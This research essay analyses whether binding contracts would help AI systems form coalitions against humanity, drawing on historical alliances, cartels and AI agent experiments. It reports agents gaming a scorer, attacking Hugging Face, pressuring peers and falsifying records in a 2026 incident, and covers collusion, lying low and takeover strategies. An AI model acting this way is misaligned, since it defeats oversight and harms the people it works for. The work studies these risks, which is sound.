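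AI models can misread even short programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when names in the programs were scrambled to hide their meaning. Newer models would probably do better, but a single misreading could cause a coalition to fail.

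An AI system could also show its partner one program and run another, or sign a contract and have a copy that hadn't signed it do what the contract forbids. The partner would therefore need to check the machines the system runs on as well as its code.

Another doubt is that a party that commits first can use its commitment as a threat, like the town that would pay only 45 for a bridge. Suppose two systems could share 10, and one irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 9. The other's best reply is to take 1. If both rush to commit this way, they get nothing.

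### Language models that can sign contracts

Researchers first tried some of these commitment devices on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which such agents could inspect each other's inner workings but did not settle on cooperation. Each agent had to be built for a particular device, whereas a language model can read the rules of almost any game.

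Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms in *CoopEval*. They told six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to earn as many points as possible in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others. In some versions, the players could sign a contract that set payments between them based on their actions. In others, they could let a mediator choose for them.

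Each player proposed a contract or a mediator, and the group voted on which to use. A mediator was a program with a public rule, such as cooperating for both players if both let it choose, and defecting for a player if only that player does. A player who uses such a mediator can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if the other player uses it too.

The researchers scored the results from 0%, if everyone defects, to 100%, if everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

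| Device | Share of the possible gain | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with changing partners | 23% to 32% | Not measured |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a commitment device, the newer models nearly always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time. Contracts recovered about 79% of the gain the players would otherwise have lost ((80 − 7) ÷ (100 − 7)).

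Repeated games with the same partner are a harder test of whether contracts help, because repetition partly replaces enforcement. Agents in these games still lost 41% of the possible gain, compared with 20% under contracts, but the difference disappeared once the better-scoring models had spread. Capable agents that keep meeting the same partner may therefore gain little from a binding contract.

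In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts in a longer task. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but nothing makes them keep these promises.

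Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and the small Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games. That rose to 79% when they could first negotiate a contract that a program enforced, so the contracts prevented 46% of the failures.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract, with both players finishing in only 46% of games. A separate model read the negotiation and judged which moves the agreement covered. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for both players to finish. But players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer further deals, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. Like the joint ventures with gaps in their contracts, the players still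 had to cooperate on whatever the contract left out.

### When one agent needs the other less

On 40 of the 80 boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help. With the automatically enforced contract, Blue's average reward was 68% higher than with no contract, while Red's did not change significantly.

A better bargainer in Red's position could have gained too. Suppose each player has 16 chips and needs six moves to reach the goal. Red can go alone and finish with 10 chips, for 20 + 50 = 70 points, while Blue gets stuck and scores 0. If Red supplies the chip for one of Blue's moves and Blue supplies the chips for two of Red's, Red finishes with 75 points and Blue with 65. But Red may have to take a different route to use Blue's chips. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often failed to work out the contract and the new route together, and settled for balanced deals.

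In another version of the game, the players negotiated how many of their final points to give each other. This made it easier for Red to exploit its position. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received points from the other for finishing. Red gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. So the same kind of model struck balanced or lopsided bargains depending on what the contract covered.

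Tewolde and colleagues also found that contracts were harder to design when the players had different roles. In their trust game, both players get 4 if neither cooperates. If the first player invests, the second can split the proceeds, giving each 10, or keep all 20. To make splitting the better choice, a contract must penalize the second player by more than 10 for keeping everything. Most models' proposals made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time in this game, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma and 94% in a game about contributing to a common fund.

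Binding contracts don't seem to settle disputes over the split, as with the unequal players in the laboratory. These results probably understate how hard those disputes could become, because a more capable Red would see that it could demand more and might refuse a deal that gave it nothing.

### Agents that exchange programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point and makes that player lose 2. They could rewrite their programs after every ten-round match, so each program committed its agent for only one match at a time.

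Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition between three types of agent, which were told either to maximise their own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting others, or to use deception where it helped. The outcome depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their own score took over.

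The programs examined each other's code most in the first match and much less later, as the agents learned to respond to how their partners had behaved. The main results show that code-reading leaves room for deception, but not how much cooperation it caused, because they include no agents that were unable to read code.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately, but some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that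 hosts AI models and datasets.

About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were almost all GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A general way to fool it would have helped them all, and one agent's success would not have reduced another's.

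Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical, but they expected it to help the group's research and tended to want to help their "peers".

Some agents took risks for the group by running experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left, and pressured some of them by arguing that they had already lost their chance of a good score. Some of these sacrifices were therefore small. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

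The agents had no known way to make binding promises. They used informal rules, such as asking others to hold off or giving them a chance to veto a plan, but some agents ignored these and conflicts broke out. On 13 July, two days after the attack began, one agent introduced cryptographic signatures because agents had been misidentifying each other. At least 19 agents adopted them. The signatures helped show who had sent a message but did not commit the sender to anything.

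METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These cases were small, obvious tests, but they show that an agent's own records may be poor evidence for a partner checking whether the agent kept a promise.

Hundreds of near-identical agents cooperated in this incident without needing binding contracts. The incident cannot show whether they cooperated because they were alike, because they had a common aim, or because of their training. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations.

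Likeness alone does not seem to be enough to make agents keep their promises. The pairs in Wyse and colleagues' experiment were copies of the same model, yet they broke about a third of their promises. A player in that experiment could save chips by breaking a promise, while the agents in the July incident mostly gained from each other's discoveries. The experiment and the incident also involved different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

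The figure of 700 out of 1,200 leaves out the many agents that never took part in the exchange of messages, so it is not the chance that a typical AI agent would join an attack. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warned that those agents might have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the *Brief independent investigation* that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They formed a coalition to cheat on a test, and it is uncertain how many would have joined one with a more harmful aim.

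### How many failures binding contracts prevented

Commitment problems caused most of the failures in the contract experiments. Conflicts of interest mattered more when the players were unequal, and mistakes by weaker models added to the failures. Private information played little part because the players knew the rules and payoffs, and none of the experiments tested conditional disclosure. The games also excluded external causes. The July incident cannot be counted here because nobody recorded how many attempts at cooperation failed for lack of a contract.

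Program-enforced contracts prevented about 45% to 80% of the failures. The low figure comes from the boards where neither player could finish alone. The high figure comes from *CoopEval*, comparing games with contracts to games without a device of any kind, and it measures the gain lost rather than the number of failed games. Comparing contracts with repeated games instead gives about 50%. Contracts would probably prevent a smaller share of failures in real coalitions of AI systems, because the researchers chose games in which the temptation to defect was the main obstacle and cooperation was clearly worth having.

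## Coalitions missing from the historical samples

Researchers who tested contracts on students and AI agents set up the games themselves, so they knew about every attempt at cooperation. Historians mostly know about coalitions that formed, and often only about those that lasted long enough to attract attention. If the missing coalitions failed for different reasons, the historical records are misleading about how many failures a binding contract would have prevented.

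Suppose 100 groups could each gain by forming a coalition. Forty never form one, and in 30 of these the would-be partners do not trust each other. The other 60 do form coalitions, but 20 of these later fail, four because a member betrays the rest.

| | Groups | Failures | Failures from lack of trust | Commitment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | 40 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Formed | 60 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
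| All | 100 | 60 | 34 | 57% |

A historian who studies the 20 recorded failures will find that distrust caused 20% of them. Among all 60 failures, including the 40 coalitions that never formed, it caused 57%. But if distrust had stopped only four of those 40, its overall share would be 8 out of 60, or 13%. Whether the historian's figure is too low or too high therefore depends on why coalitions fail to form.

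### Talks that never begin

Parties who expect betrayal have little reason to negotiate. In Fearon's model, two countries can cooperate indefinitely, but either can cheat for a time Δ before the other notices and ends the cooperation for good. Each gets z a year by cooperating and a by cheating unnoticed, and loses c a year once cooperation has ended. If r is the rate at which they discount the future, keeping the deal pays when

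Δ ≤ (1/r) × ln((a + c)/(a − z))

With z = 0.5, a = 2, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year, the limit is 10 × ln 2, or about seven years. Both countries keep the deal if cheating would be discovered within five years, but if discovery would take ten, both would cheat, and both know it. In the second case, they may hold vague talks for show, discuss how to improve monitoring, or not talk at all, however much they would gain from a deal that both kept.

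Scholars who look for serious negotiations will therefore find mostly cases in which the countries expected to be able to catch cheats. In those cases, quarrels over terms will look like the main obstacle. Fearon suggests instead studying an issue such as arms control over many years, including the years without serious talks. New technology can also show what had prevented agreement. Satellites, for example, let countries monitor each other's weapons, which made some arms treaties feasible for the first time.

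Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, whom Fearon quotes, found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. They thought it unlikely that fear of deliberate cheating explained most missed opportunities for cooperation, particularly among Western nations. But Western governments deal with each other constantly and can observe each other's economic policies fairly easily, so they are among the least likely to be held back by distrust.

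Douglas Gibler found that leaders who had violated agreements formed fewer new alliances, which fits the idea that states avoid signing alliances with partners they distrust. *Previous commitments & future promises* argues that his models leave out how power and democracy affect a state's chances of forming an alliance, so reputation may explain less than it seems to.

### Alliance talks that ended without a treaty

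Some coalitions that never formed left a record because the parties negotiated first. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) combined new data on failed alliance talks in Europe with existing records of signed treaties. In his book *Arguing About Alliances* (2019), he uses such data to study why some talks fail. Its statistics cover talks from 1815 to 1945 on pacts to defend or attack, with at least one European country and no more than five participants. Failed talks make up half of the sample, according to a review of the book in *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

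Poast argues that countries reach agreement easily when their war plans are compatible, meaning that they want to fight the same enemies in the same places and in similar ways. When their plans differ, countries with a good outside option can refuse to compromise, while those without one are more likely to give way. Distrust plays little part in this explanation.

The 1901 alliance talks between Britain and Germany failed because the two countries had different war plans and each had alternatives to an agreement. Britain, for example, could stay out of European alliances and work with Japan in Asia. NATO's founders also began with different plans, but not all of them had a good alternative, and they signed a treaty in 1949.

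If Poast is right, most failed talks broke down over conflicting interests, and a binding contract would not have saved them. But the reviewers question how far war plans explain the results. Tongfi Kim points out that three of the seven negotiations in Poast's most promising category produced alliances that soon collapsed. Bulgaria, for example, signed pacts with Serbia and Greece in 1912 and was fighting both by mid-1913. Kim also suspects that a country desperate for an ally will propose a plan close to what its partner wants, which makes the two countries' plans look more compatible than they are.

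Brett Ashley Leeds adds that allies must also agree on what is worth a war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to form an alliance in 1939. The Soviet Union was willing to divide Poland with Germany, but Britain and France were not. This too was a conflict of interest, though not over military methods.

Scott Wolford raises the problem that most affects the trust question. If countries rule out unreliable partners before talks begin, nearly all those that negotiate will be fairly reliable. Reliability will then seem to make no difference to whether talks succeed, even if it determined who was invited. Poast's theory is compatible with this because it explains what happens once talks have begun and doesn't address why other countries never started them.

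*The Political Origins of Alliances*, Pollmann's 2023 doctoral thesis, reached a similar conclusion. She compared eight alliances that formed with six that failed during negotiation, and looked for seven kinds of worry about joining. The most serious worry, that the partners did not face the same threat, was a major concern in nine of the 14 cases. Fear that a partner would defect was too rare to analyse. Pollmann speculates that such fear, where it exists, keeps negotiations from starting.

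She also paired each failure with a similar success. In four of the six pairs, domestic politics explained the different results better than the strategic merits of the alliance did. Her thesis and Poast's book therefore both indicate that distrust seldom ends talks that have begun. Neither can show how often distrust prevents talks from starting, and 14 cases is a small sample.

### Alliances that nobody attacked

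Compliance rates, which range from about half to three quarters once researchers take account of treaty wording, cover only alliances that a war has tested. An enemy is less likely to attack a country if it expects the country's allies to fight, so the most dependable alliances may never face a test.

Suppose 80 out of 100 alliances would hold if attacked. Enemies can partly tell which ones, so they attack 5% of those 80 and 30% of the other 20. Ten alliances are attacked and four hold, so researchers report a compliance rate of 40%. If every alliance had faced an attack, the rate would have been 80%.

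Storm shows that the share of defence alliances tested by war has fallen. Of those active between 1816 and 1944, 53% faced at least one war that called on the allies to act, compared with 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. The number of tests also fell, even though the number of active defence alliances rose from 104 to 178. Only five of the 19 American defence alliances were tested.

Storm argues that an alliance that deters attack is reliable and should be counted as reliable. But wars between states have become less common for many reasons, and an alliance that nobody attacked may have had no enemy willing to fight. She also reports Kuo's finding that untested alliances contain more democracies and more trade, both of which could reduce conflict without a treaty. The researchers she criticises count only wars between states, so they leave out the attacks of 11 September 2001, after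 which NATO invoked its promise of collective defence for the only time.

According to the online textbook chapter *Do Alliances Deter?*, scholars still disagree over whether alliances promote peace. So nobody can say how much of the low compliance rate since 1945 is due to enemies choosing the weakest targets.

This bias makes promises look less reliable than they are, and so exaggerates how many alliances a binding contract could save. In the example, the tested cases suggest that contracts might save up to 60% of alliances, when at most 20% would have failed. We can infer less from the bias about why alliances fail, because an enemy may expect an ally to stay at home either because the ally does not care about the outcome or because it would suffer little for breaking its word.

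### Promises that ask for little

States can also avoid commitment problems by promising very little. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment plays little part in this. In their view, violations usually come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the means to comply, or from social and economic changes that nobody could control. They argued that better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness would improve compliance more than penalties would.

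Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that an orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid embarrassment by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

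States likewise choose treaties they expect to keep. Downs and his colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country promises to cut its tariffs from 20% to 19% when it was going to do so anyway, the treaty has no depth and the country will comply perfectly.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Suppose a modest treaty brings each partner 16 a year, and cheating would bring an extra 16 once. Suspending cooperation for a year wipes out that extra gain. If a deeper treaty brings 32 a year but cheating would bring an extra 64, the suspension has to last two years.

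Downs and colleagues modeled two countries whose tariffs would be 100% without a treaty. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% required punishing cheating for two periods. Even if the punishment lasted forever, the deepest cut they could sustain was about 37%. With a binding contract they could cut further, and both would gain. The records would show only that they had kept a modest treaty, although a commitment problem had prevented a better one.

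Critics can object that a treaty's depth is hard to measure, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without it. Downs and his colleagues admit that their measure is crude, and it makes a treaty look shallow in policy areas where states had little to gain from cooperating. They also grant that a modest treaty may still bring large benefits.

*Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* also argues that outside enforcement, such as courts and binding arbitration, can interfere with the informal ways partners keep each other honest. In some cases the best arrangement would limit coercion or do without it. If so, stronger penalties will not always lead to deeper treaties. An unbreakable promise would avoid this problem because it would not depend on those informal methods.

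Distrust does not always produce a shallow treaty, either, since the closer military integration that Leppo describes makes an alliance deeper.

### Cartels that collapsed before anyone noticed

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 prosecuted cartels, which lasted 8.1 years on average. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less. They warn that very short-lived cartels may form and disappear without the authorities noticing, so the true average is probably lower.

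Suppose 50 cartels collapse after one year and 50 last ten years, and each year of operation gives investigators a 10% chance of eventually discovering a cartel. They will discover about five of the short-lived cartels, but 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the others, or about 33. Short-lived cartels will then make up 13% of the sample, although they were half of all cartels. If most short-lived cartels collapsed through cheating, the sample will greatly understate how often cheating ends a cartel.

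Tougher policing may strengthen the bias. Harrington and Chang argued in 2008 that when the authorities become more likely to catch cartels, the least stable ones collapse at once, which leaves longer-lasting ones to be discovered. Levenstein and Suslow's data fit this prediction. The cartels caught most recently had lasted longer than those caught between 1995 and 1998, just after American enforcement became more aggressive.

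There is little direct evidence that cheating ends cartels especially early. The six prosecuted cartels that ended mainly through cheating lasted 7.7 years on average, close to the average for the whole sample, while those that lost out to outside competitors lasted 6.4 years. But the sample is missing the cartels that collapsed early, where early cheating would show up. Some of those may have collapsed because their members never agreed on quotas, which would be a division dispute rather than cheating.

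### How far the missing coalitions change the estimate

In the example, distrust caused 57% of the failures. A binding contract would prevent a smaller share, because groups that overcome distrust can still fail for other reasons. Distrust stopped 30 groups from forming a coalition. Of the other 70, ten could not agree and 16 later failed for reasons other than betrayal, so 26 of the 70, or 37%, failed for reasons other than distrust. If the 30 distrustful groups had a binding contract and then failed at the same rate, about 11 would still fail and 19 would succeed. The contract would also save the four betrayed coalitions, so it would prevent 23 of the 60 failures, or 38%. That is still nearly twice the historian's 20%.

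The answer also depends on which groups count as possible coalitions. If we added 100 groups that had nothing to gain from cooperating, none would form a coalition, and the commitment share would fall from 57% (34 of 60) to 21% (34 of 160). Almost any set of countries or firms could form a coalition, so a researcher has to decide which had enough to gain to be worth counting.

Selection can distort comparisons of enforcement too. The UN tends to send peacekeepers to the harder civil wars, for example, which makes outside guarantees look less useful than they are.

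When alliance talks failed, the most common cause appears to have been conflicting interests, mainly over whom to fight and how. Private information also contributed, because a country has reason to exaggerate how easily it could manage without the alliance. Domestic politics ended some talks, and counts as an external cause when it was unrelated to the partners' aims. Commitment problems are probably concentrated among coalitions that nobody tried to negotiate and deeper agreements that partners never proposed.

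Nobody has counted these missing cases or recorded why they are missing, so nobody can give a range for the share that contracts could have prevented. The ranges based on recorded breakdowns, such as 5% to 35% for cartels, are probably too low for coalitions in general, but by an unknown amount.

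## An estimate of how much better commitment would help AI coalitions

Recorded coalition breakdowns may understate the commitment problem, but they are the best guide we have to how much binding promises would help AI systems act together against humanity. Six kinds of evidence give a range for the share of breakdowns that binding contracts could have prevented.

| Kind of coalition | Evidence | Contract-preventable share | Confidence |
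|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances tested by war | Records of kept and broken treaties | No range | – |
| Coalitions at war | Recorded withdrawals, case histories | No range | – |
| Private cartels | Recorded causes of breakdown | 5% to 35%, probably in the lower half | Moderate |
| Commodity agreements | Five case histories | 0% to 40%, probably near the bottom | Low |
| Multiparty governments | Experts' judgements on 53 early endings | 0% to 43%, probably below 20% | Low to moderate |
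| Joint ventures | Statistics on endings, managers' accounts | No range | – |
| Civil war settlements | Comparison with and without outside guarantees | 30% to 65% | Moderate |
| Student volunteers | Experiments | 15% to 70% | High for the games, low for real coalitions |
| AI agents | Experiments | 45% to 80% | High for the games, low for real coalitions |
| Coalitions that never formed | Failed talks, deals nobody proposed | No range | – |

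The midpoints of the six ranges average about 36%, but that figure means little because it gives equal weight to five commodity agreements and well over a hundred cartels. It also gives equal weight to losing a dollar in a laboratory and losing a war.

Civil war settlements deserve the most weight because betrayal can destroy the victim, as it could destroy an AI system whose partner seizes the computers that both run on. Cartels come next because their members, like AI systems plotting against humanity, have to act in secret and usually cannot enforce their agreements in court.

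The other ranges deserve less weight. Parties in government work in public and can try again after the next election. The games that AI agents played were designed to make cheating the main obstacle, so 80% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### From a share to a failure rate

Suppose a fraction F of coalitions fails when nobody can make binding promises, and perfect contracts would prevent a share s of those failures. A real mechanism would prevent only some of these, a fraction e. The new failure rate is

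F(1 − s·e)

For example, if 50 of 100 coalitions fail and s is 0.3, perfect contracts would save 15 of those 50. A mechanism with an effectiveness of 0.8 would save 12, so 38 would still fail.

| Contract-preventable share (s) | Failure rate without the mechanism | Failure rate with it (e = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

If we take s from the recorded causes of breakdown, the formula promises too much, because a coalition that escapes betrayal this year may fail for another reason next year. Suppose betrayal ends coalitions at a steady rate of 0.05 a year and all other causes together end them at 0.15. The chance that a coalition lasts five years is

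exp(−(0.05 + 0.15) × 5) = 37%

Without betrayal, exp(−0.15 × 5) = 47% of coalitions would survive five years. The simple formula gives 53%, which is too high because it assumes that all the coalitions that ended in betrayal, a quarter of the recorded endings, would otherwise have survived. About 5 in every 100 coalitions would escape betrayal but fail for some other reason within the five years.

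The error grows with the time a coalition has to last. In this example, removing betrayal prevents 23% of failures over one year, 17% over five years and 3% over twenty. The estimate therefore needs almost no correction for a coalition that has to hold together for a few weeks, but a large one for a coalition that has to share power for decades.

The ranges for cartels, commodity agreements and governments need this correction because they rely on recorded causes. The range for civil wars mostly doesn't need it, because it compares settlements with and without a guarantor, and a guaranteed settlement that failed for some other reason already counts as a failure.

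### The number of members

As with military pacts, small improvements in reliability matter more when a coalition needs all of several members to stay. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of staying, all ten stay only 35% of the time. Suppose half of the departures happen because members can't make binding promises, and a mechanism prevents all of those. Each member then has a 95% chance of staying, and the whole coalition holds 60% of the time.

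| Members, all of them needed | Each stays with probability 0.9 | Each stays with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% |

The table assumes that members decide independently. Copies of the same AI model may not, since whatever persuades one to leave may persuade them all. If each of ten copies had a 90% chance of staying and they always made the same choice, all ten would stay 90% of the time. The table also assumes that one departure ruins the plan, as it would if the member who left warned people. If any seven of the ten were enough, and members with the same 90% chance of staying decided independently, the coalition would hold 99% of the time, so better promises would help very little.

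### Would misaligned AI systems cooperate with each other?

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They compare setting AI systems against each other to having a few children govern a city of sociopaths. The children use a chest of treasure to reward sociopaths who inform on plotters, which works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

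In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares add that two AI systems might inspect each other's minds for honesty or oversee the building of a third system that both trust. People could not join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know that several AI systems of similar ability will exist, and they think a single system might dominate instead.

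*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems could ally without any of these special abilities. In its example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often. Each soon learns what the tribe has offered its rival and can make the rival a better offer. To ally in the same way, AI systems would need only to communicate more easily with each other than with people.

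A commenter replied that colonial powers did fight each other, often with local allies, and thought the choice of ally helped explain why the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. On this view, AI systems that partly share human values would side with people, and the others would form a rival coalition of convenience. This objection is strongest if some AI systems care about people, but the original argument assumes that none do.

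The tribe's story is also more about reaching a deal than keeping one. Frequent meetings help rivals settle disputes over division and learn private information about each other's real limits, but they do less to stop a partner from cheating once it has what it wants.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects that collusion can be avoided. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects), he lists conditions that make it harder: many participants, plans that fail if one participant defects, different histories and objectives, limited communication, and decisions that each system makes only once. He argues that developers have practical reasons to build AI systems this way, because they would want several systems to propose answers and several others to look for faults, and any one of the critics could expose a plot.

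Drexler's argument is about what developers could do, but they have not always done it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of one model, and they found a way to leave messages for each other. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 472* that agents finding ways to communicate is one of the things that has worried him most about this attack and a June incident involving a German website.

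AI systems may also help each other without an agreement. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers had models write their reasoning on a scratch pad and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting another model. If such loyalty is common, fewer AI coalitions will fail through betrayal, and binding contracts will help less.

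Other writers doubt that great intelligence would be enough for AI systems to agree. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding the Cuban missile crisis, because bargaining skill does not determine which of many efficient deals to pick.

*AI 2027 Response* raises a similar doubt about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American and a Chinese AI system jointly build a successor. An AI system's values may be too mixed up with the rest of its network for anyone to transfer them to a new system in time. The two systems might prefer to fight, or to agree on something like Russian roulette, in which chance decides which one is eliminated. But that agreement would need enforcement, as would any other lottery between rivals. One reply in *Why should we expect AIs to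 coordinate well?* suggests that systems with simple goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have an advantage in merging into a joint successor.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more persuasive about AI systems far more capable than people, which might solve problems that nobody can solve today. While people still control the systems, Drexler is more persuasive, because people can choose how many there are, what each one knows and whether they can talk to each other. The first coalition dangerous to humanity would probably have to form while people still have much of that control.

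### Near-copies and strangers

Human coalitions are a poor guide to copies of one AI model that all want the same result. Such copies are not a coalition in the sense used here, because no member has a goal of its own. They can still fail to work together despite sharing a goal, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls miscoordination. A binding contract would prevent few of those failures.

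Copies can also have conflicting goals. If each copy cares about its own survival, two identical copies want different things, just as two equally selfish people do.

AI systems with unrelated goals are at the other extreme, but they may still have plenty to gain from each other. Suppose two systems both expect people to keep them from ever controlling anything. Each would prefer an even chance of controlling everything, so they could agree to take power together and then draw lots. But one would probably come out of the takeover with more computers and could ignore the result. This is Powell's problem of shifting power, and binding promises would help most in such a case.

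Most real cases would lie between these extremes. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that some pairs of systems would trust each other more easily than others. A might trust B because they have many parts in common, and B might trust C because they have worked together. A and C could then make a deal through B. The post also notes that humans evolved together and are adapted to cooperate, so they might be better at showing their honesty than AI systems that different companies trained separately.

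### Secrecy and a single chance

Cartels and governments usually have time to build trust, but a coalition against humanity might get only one chance to act. A system that plans to cheat at the decisive moment loses little by being honest until then, so a good record in small matters is weak evidence about large ones. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility* replied that the parties might break one large decision into many small ones, which would give each of them a reason to stay honest for longer. That seems hard during a takeover, because one member may reach a point where it no longer needs the others. Commitment problems are therefore more likely than in most human coalitions.

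But the need for secrecy makes the proposed solutions harder to use. *Commitment and credibility* describes an arbitrator, an AI system far more capable than the parties, which would check whether each of them meant to keep its word. The arbitrator would need so much computing power that the parties would have trouble hiding it from the people who own the computers. A successor that the parties built together would be at least as hard to hide.

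*A Common-Sense Case* grants that AI systems could not build a joint successor while humans were still around, but argues that knowing they could build one later would be enough to hold the coalition together. A member could break the promise to build it later, though, and the paper accepts that one might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. It replies that humans sometimes manage such projects, for example through international treaties. But states break between a quarter and a half of the alliance treaties that war tests, so the comparison gives only mild support to the claim that the coalition would hold.

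Some cooperation would need neither messages nor contracts. A Redwood Research post on AI swarms describes a strategy of lying low, in which early AI systems hide their aims until later, stronger ones can take over. If developers never see the early systems misbehave, they have less reason to take precautions against the later ones. The early systems would rely on the later ones to share their goals or repay them.

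### Offers from humans

People could use the same tools to win AI systems over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned systems so weak that they have at most a 1% chance of gaining much control over the future. The developer would give money to a foundation that looks after the system's interests. In return, the system would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and reveal any signals that AI systems use to collude.

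Suppose an early AI system's help would give a later system a 40% chance of taking over. The early system thinks there is a 5% chance that the later one, if it succeeded, would give it a tenth of all future resources in return, so helping is worth 0.4 × 0.05 × 10% = 0.2% of those resources. People offer the early system 1% to help them instead, which would give them a 90% chance of staying in control. It thinks there is only a 30% chance that they would keep their promise, so their offer is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 1% = 0.27%, and it sides with them.

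If the later system's promise were 80% reliable, helping it would be worth 3.2%, and people would have to offer about 12% to match that. If their own promise were completely reliable, about 3.6% would be enough. Better commitment therefore helps whichever side can use it. Redwood Research points out that people have one advantage, which is that the later system does not exist yet and so cannot negotiate with the early one. They would lose that advantage against a coalition of existing systems, and would have to rely on making their own promises more believable.

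AI systems have good reason to doubt human promises. According to Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and developers control much of what the systems see and believe. Forethought suggests that companies publish rules on when they will be honest with AI systems. The legal scholar Peter Salib goes further, arguing in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that AI systems would be less likely to attack people if they could make contracts, own property and sue.

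*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding long promises where possible. People could instead make immediate, irreversible payments for things they can verify immediately, such as evidence that a system has been cheating. But credibility is not the only barrier. The author is less than 80% sure that there will be a large and obvious range of deals acceptable to both sides. People may lack the authority to offer what the system wants, or AI may improve so fast that systems are either too weak to be worth paying or too strong to accept a deal.

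The payment needed for a deal with an AI system also depends on how much risk the system is willing to take. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. A misaligned system with that preference might accept a modest payment rather than join a rebellion that might fail.

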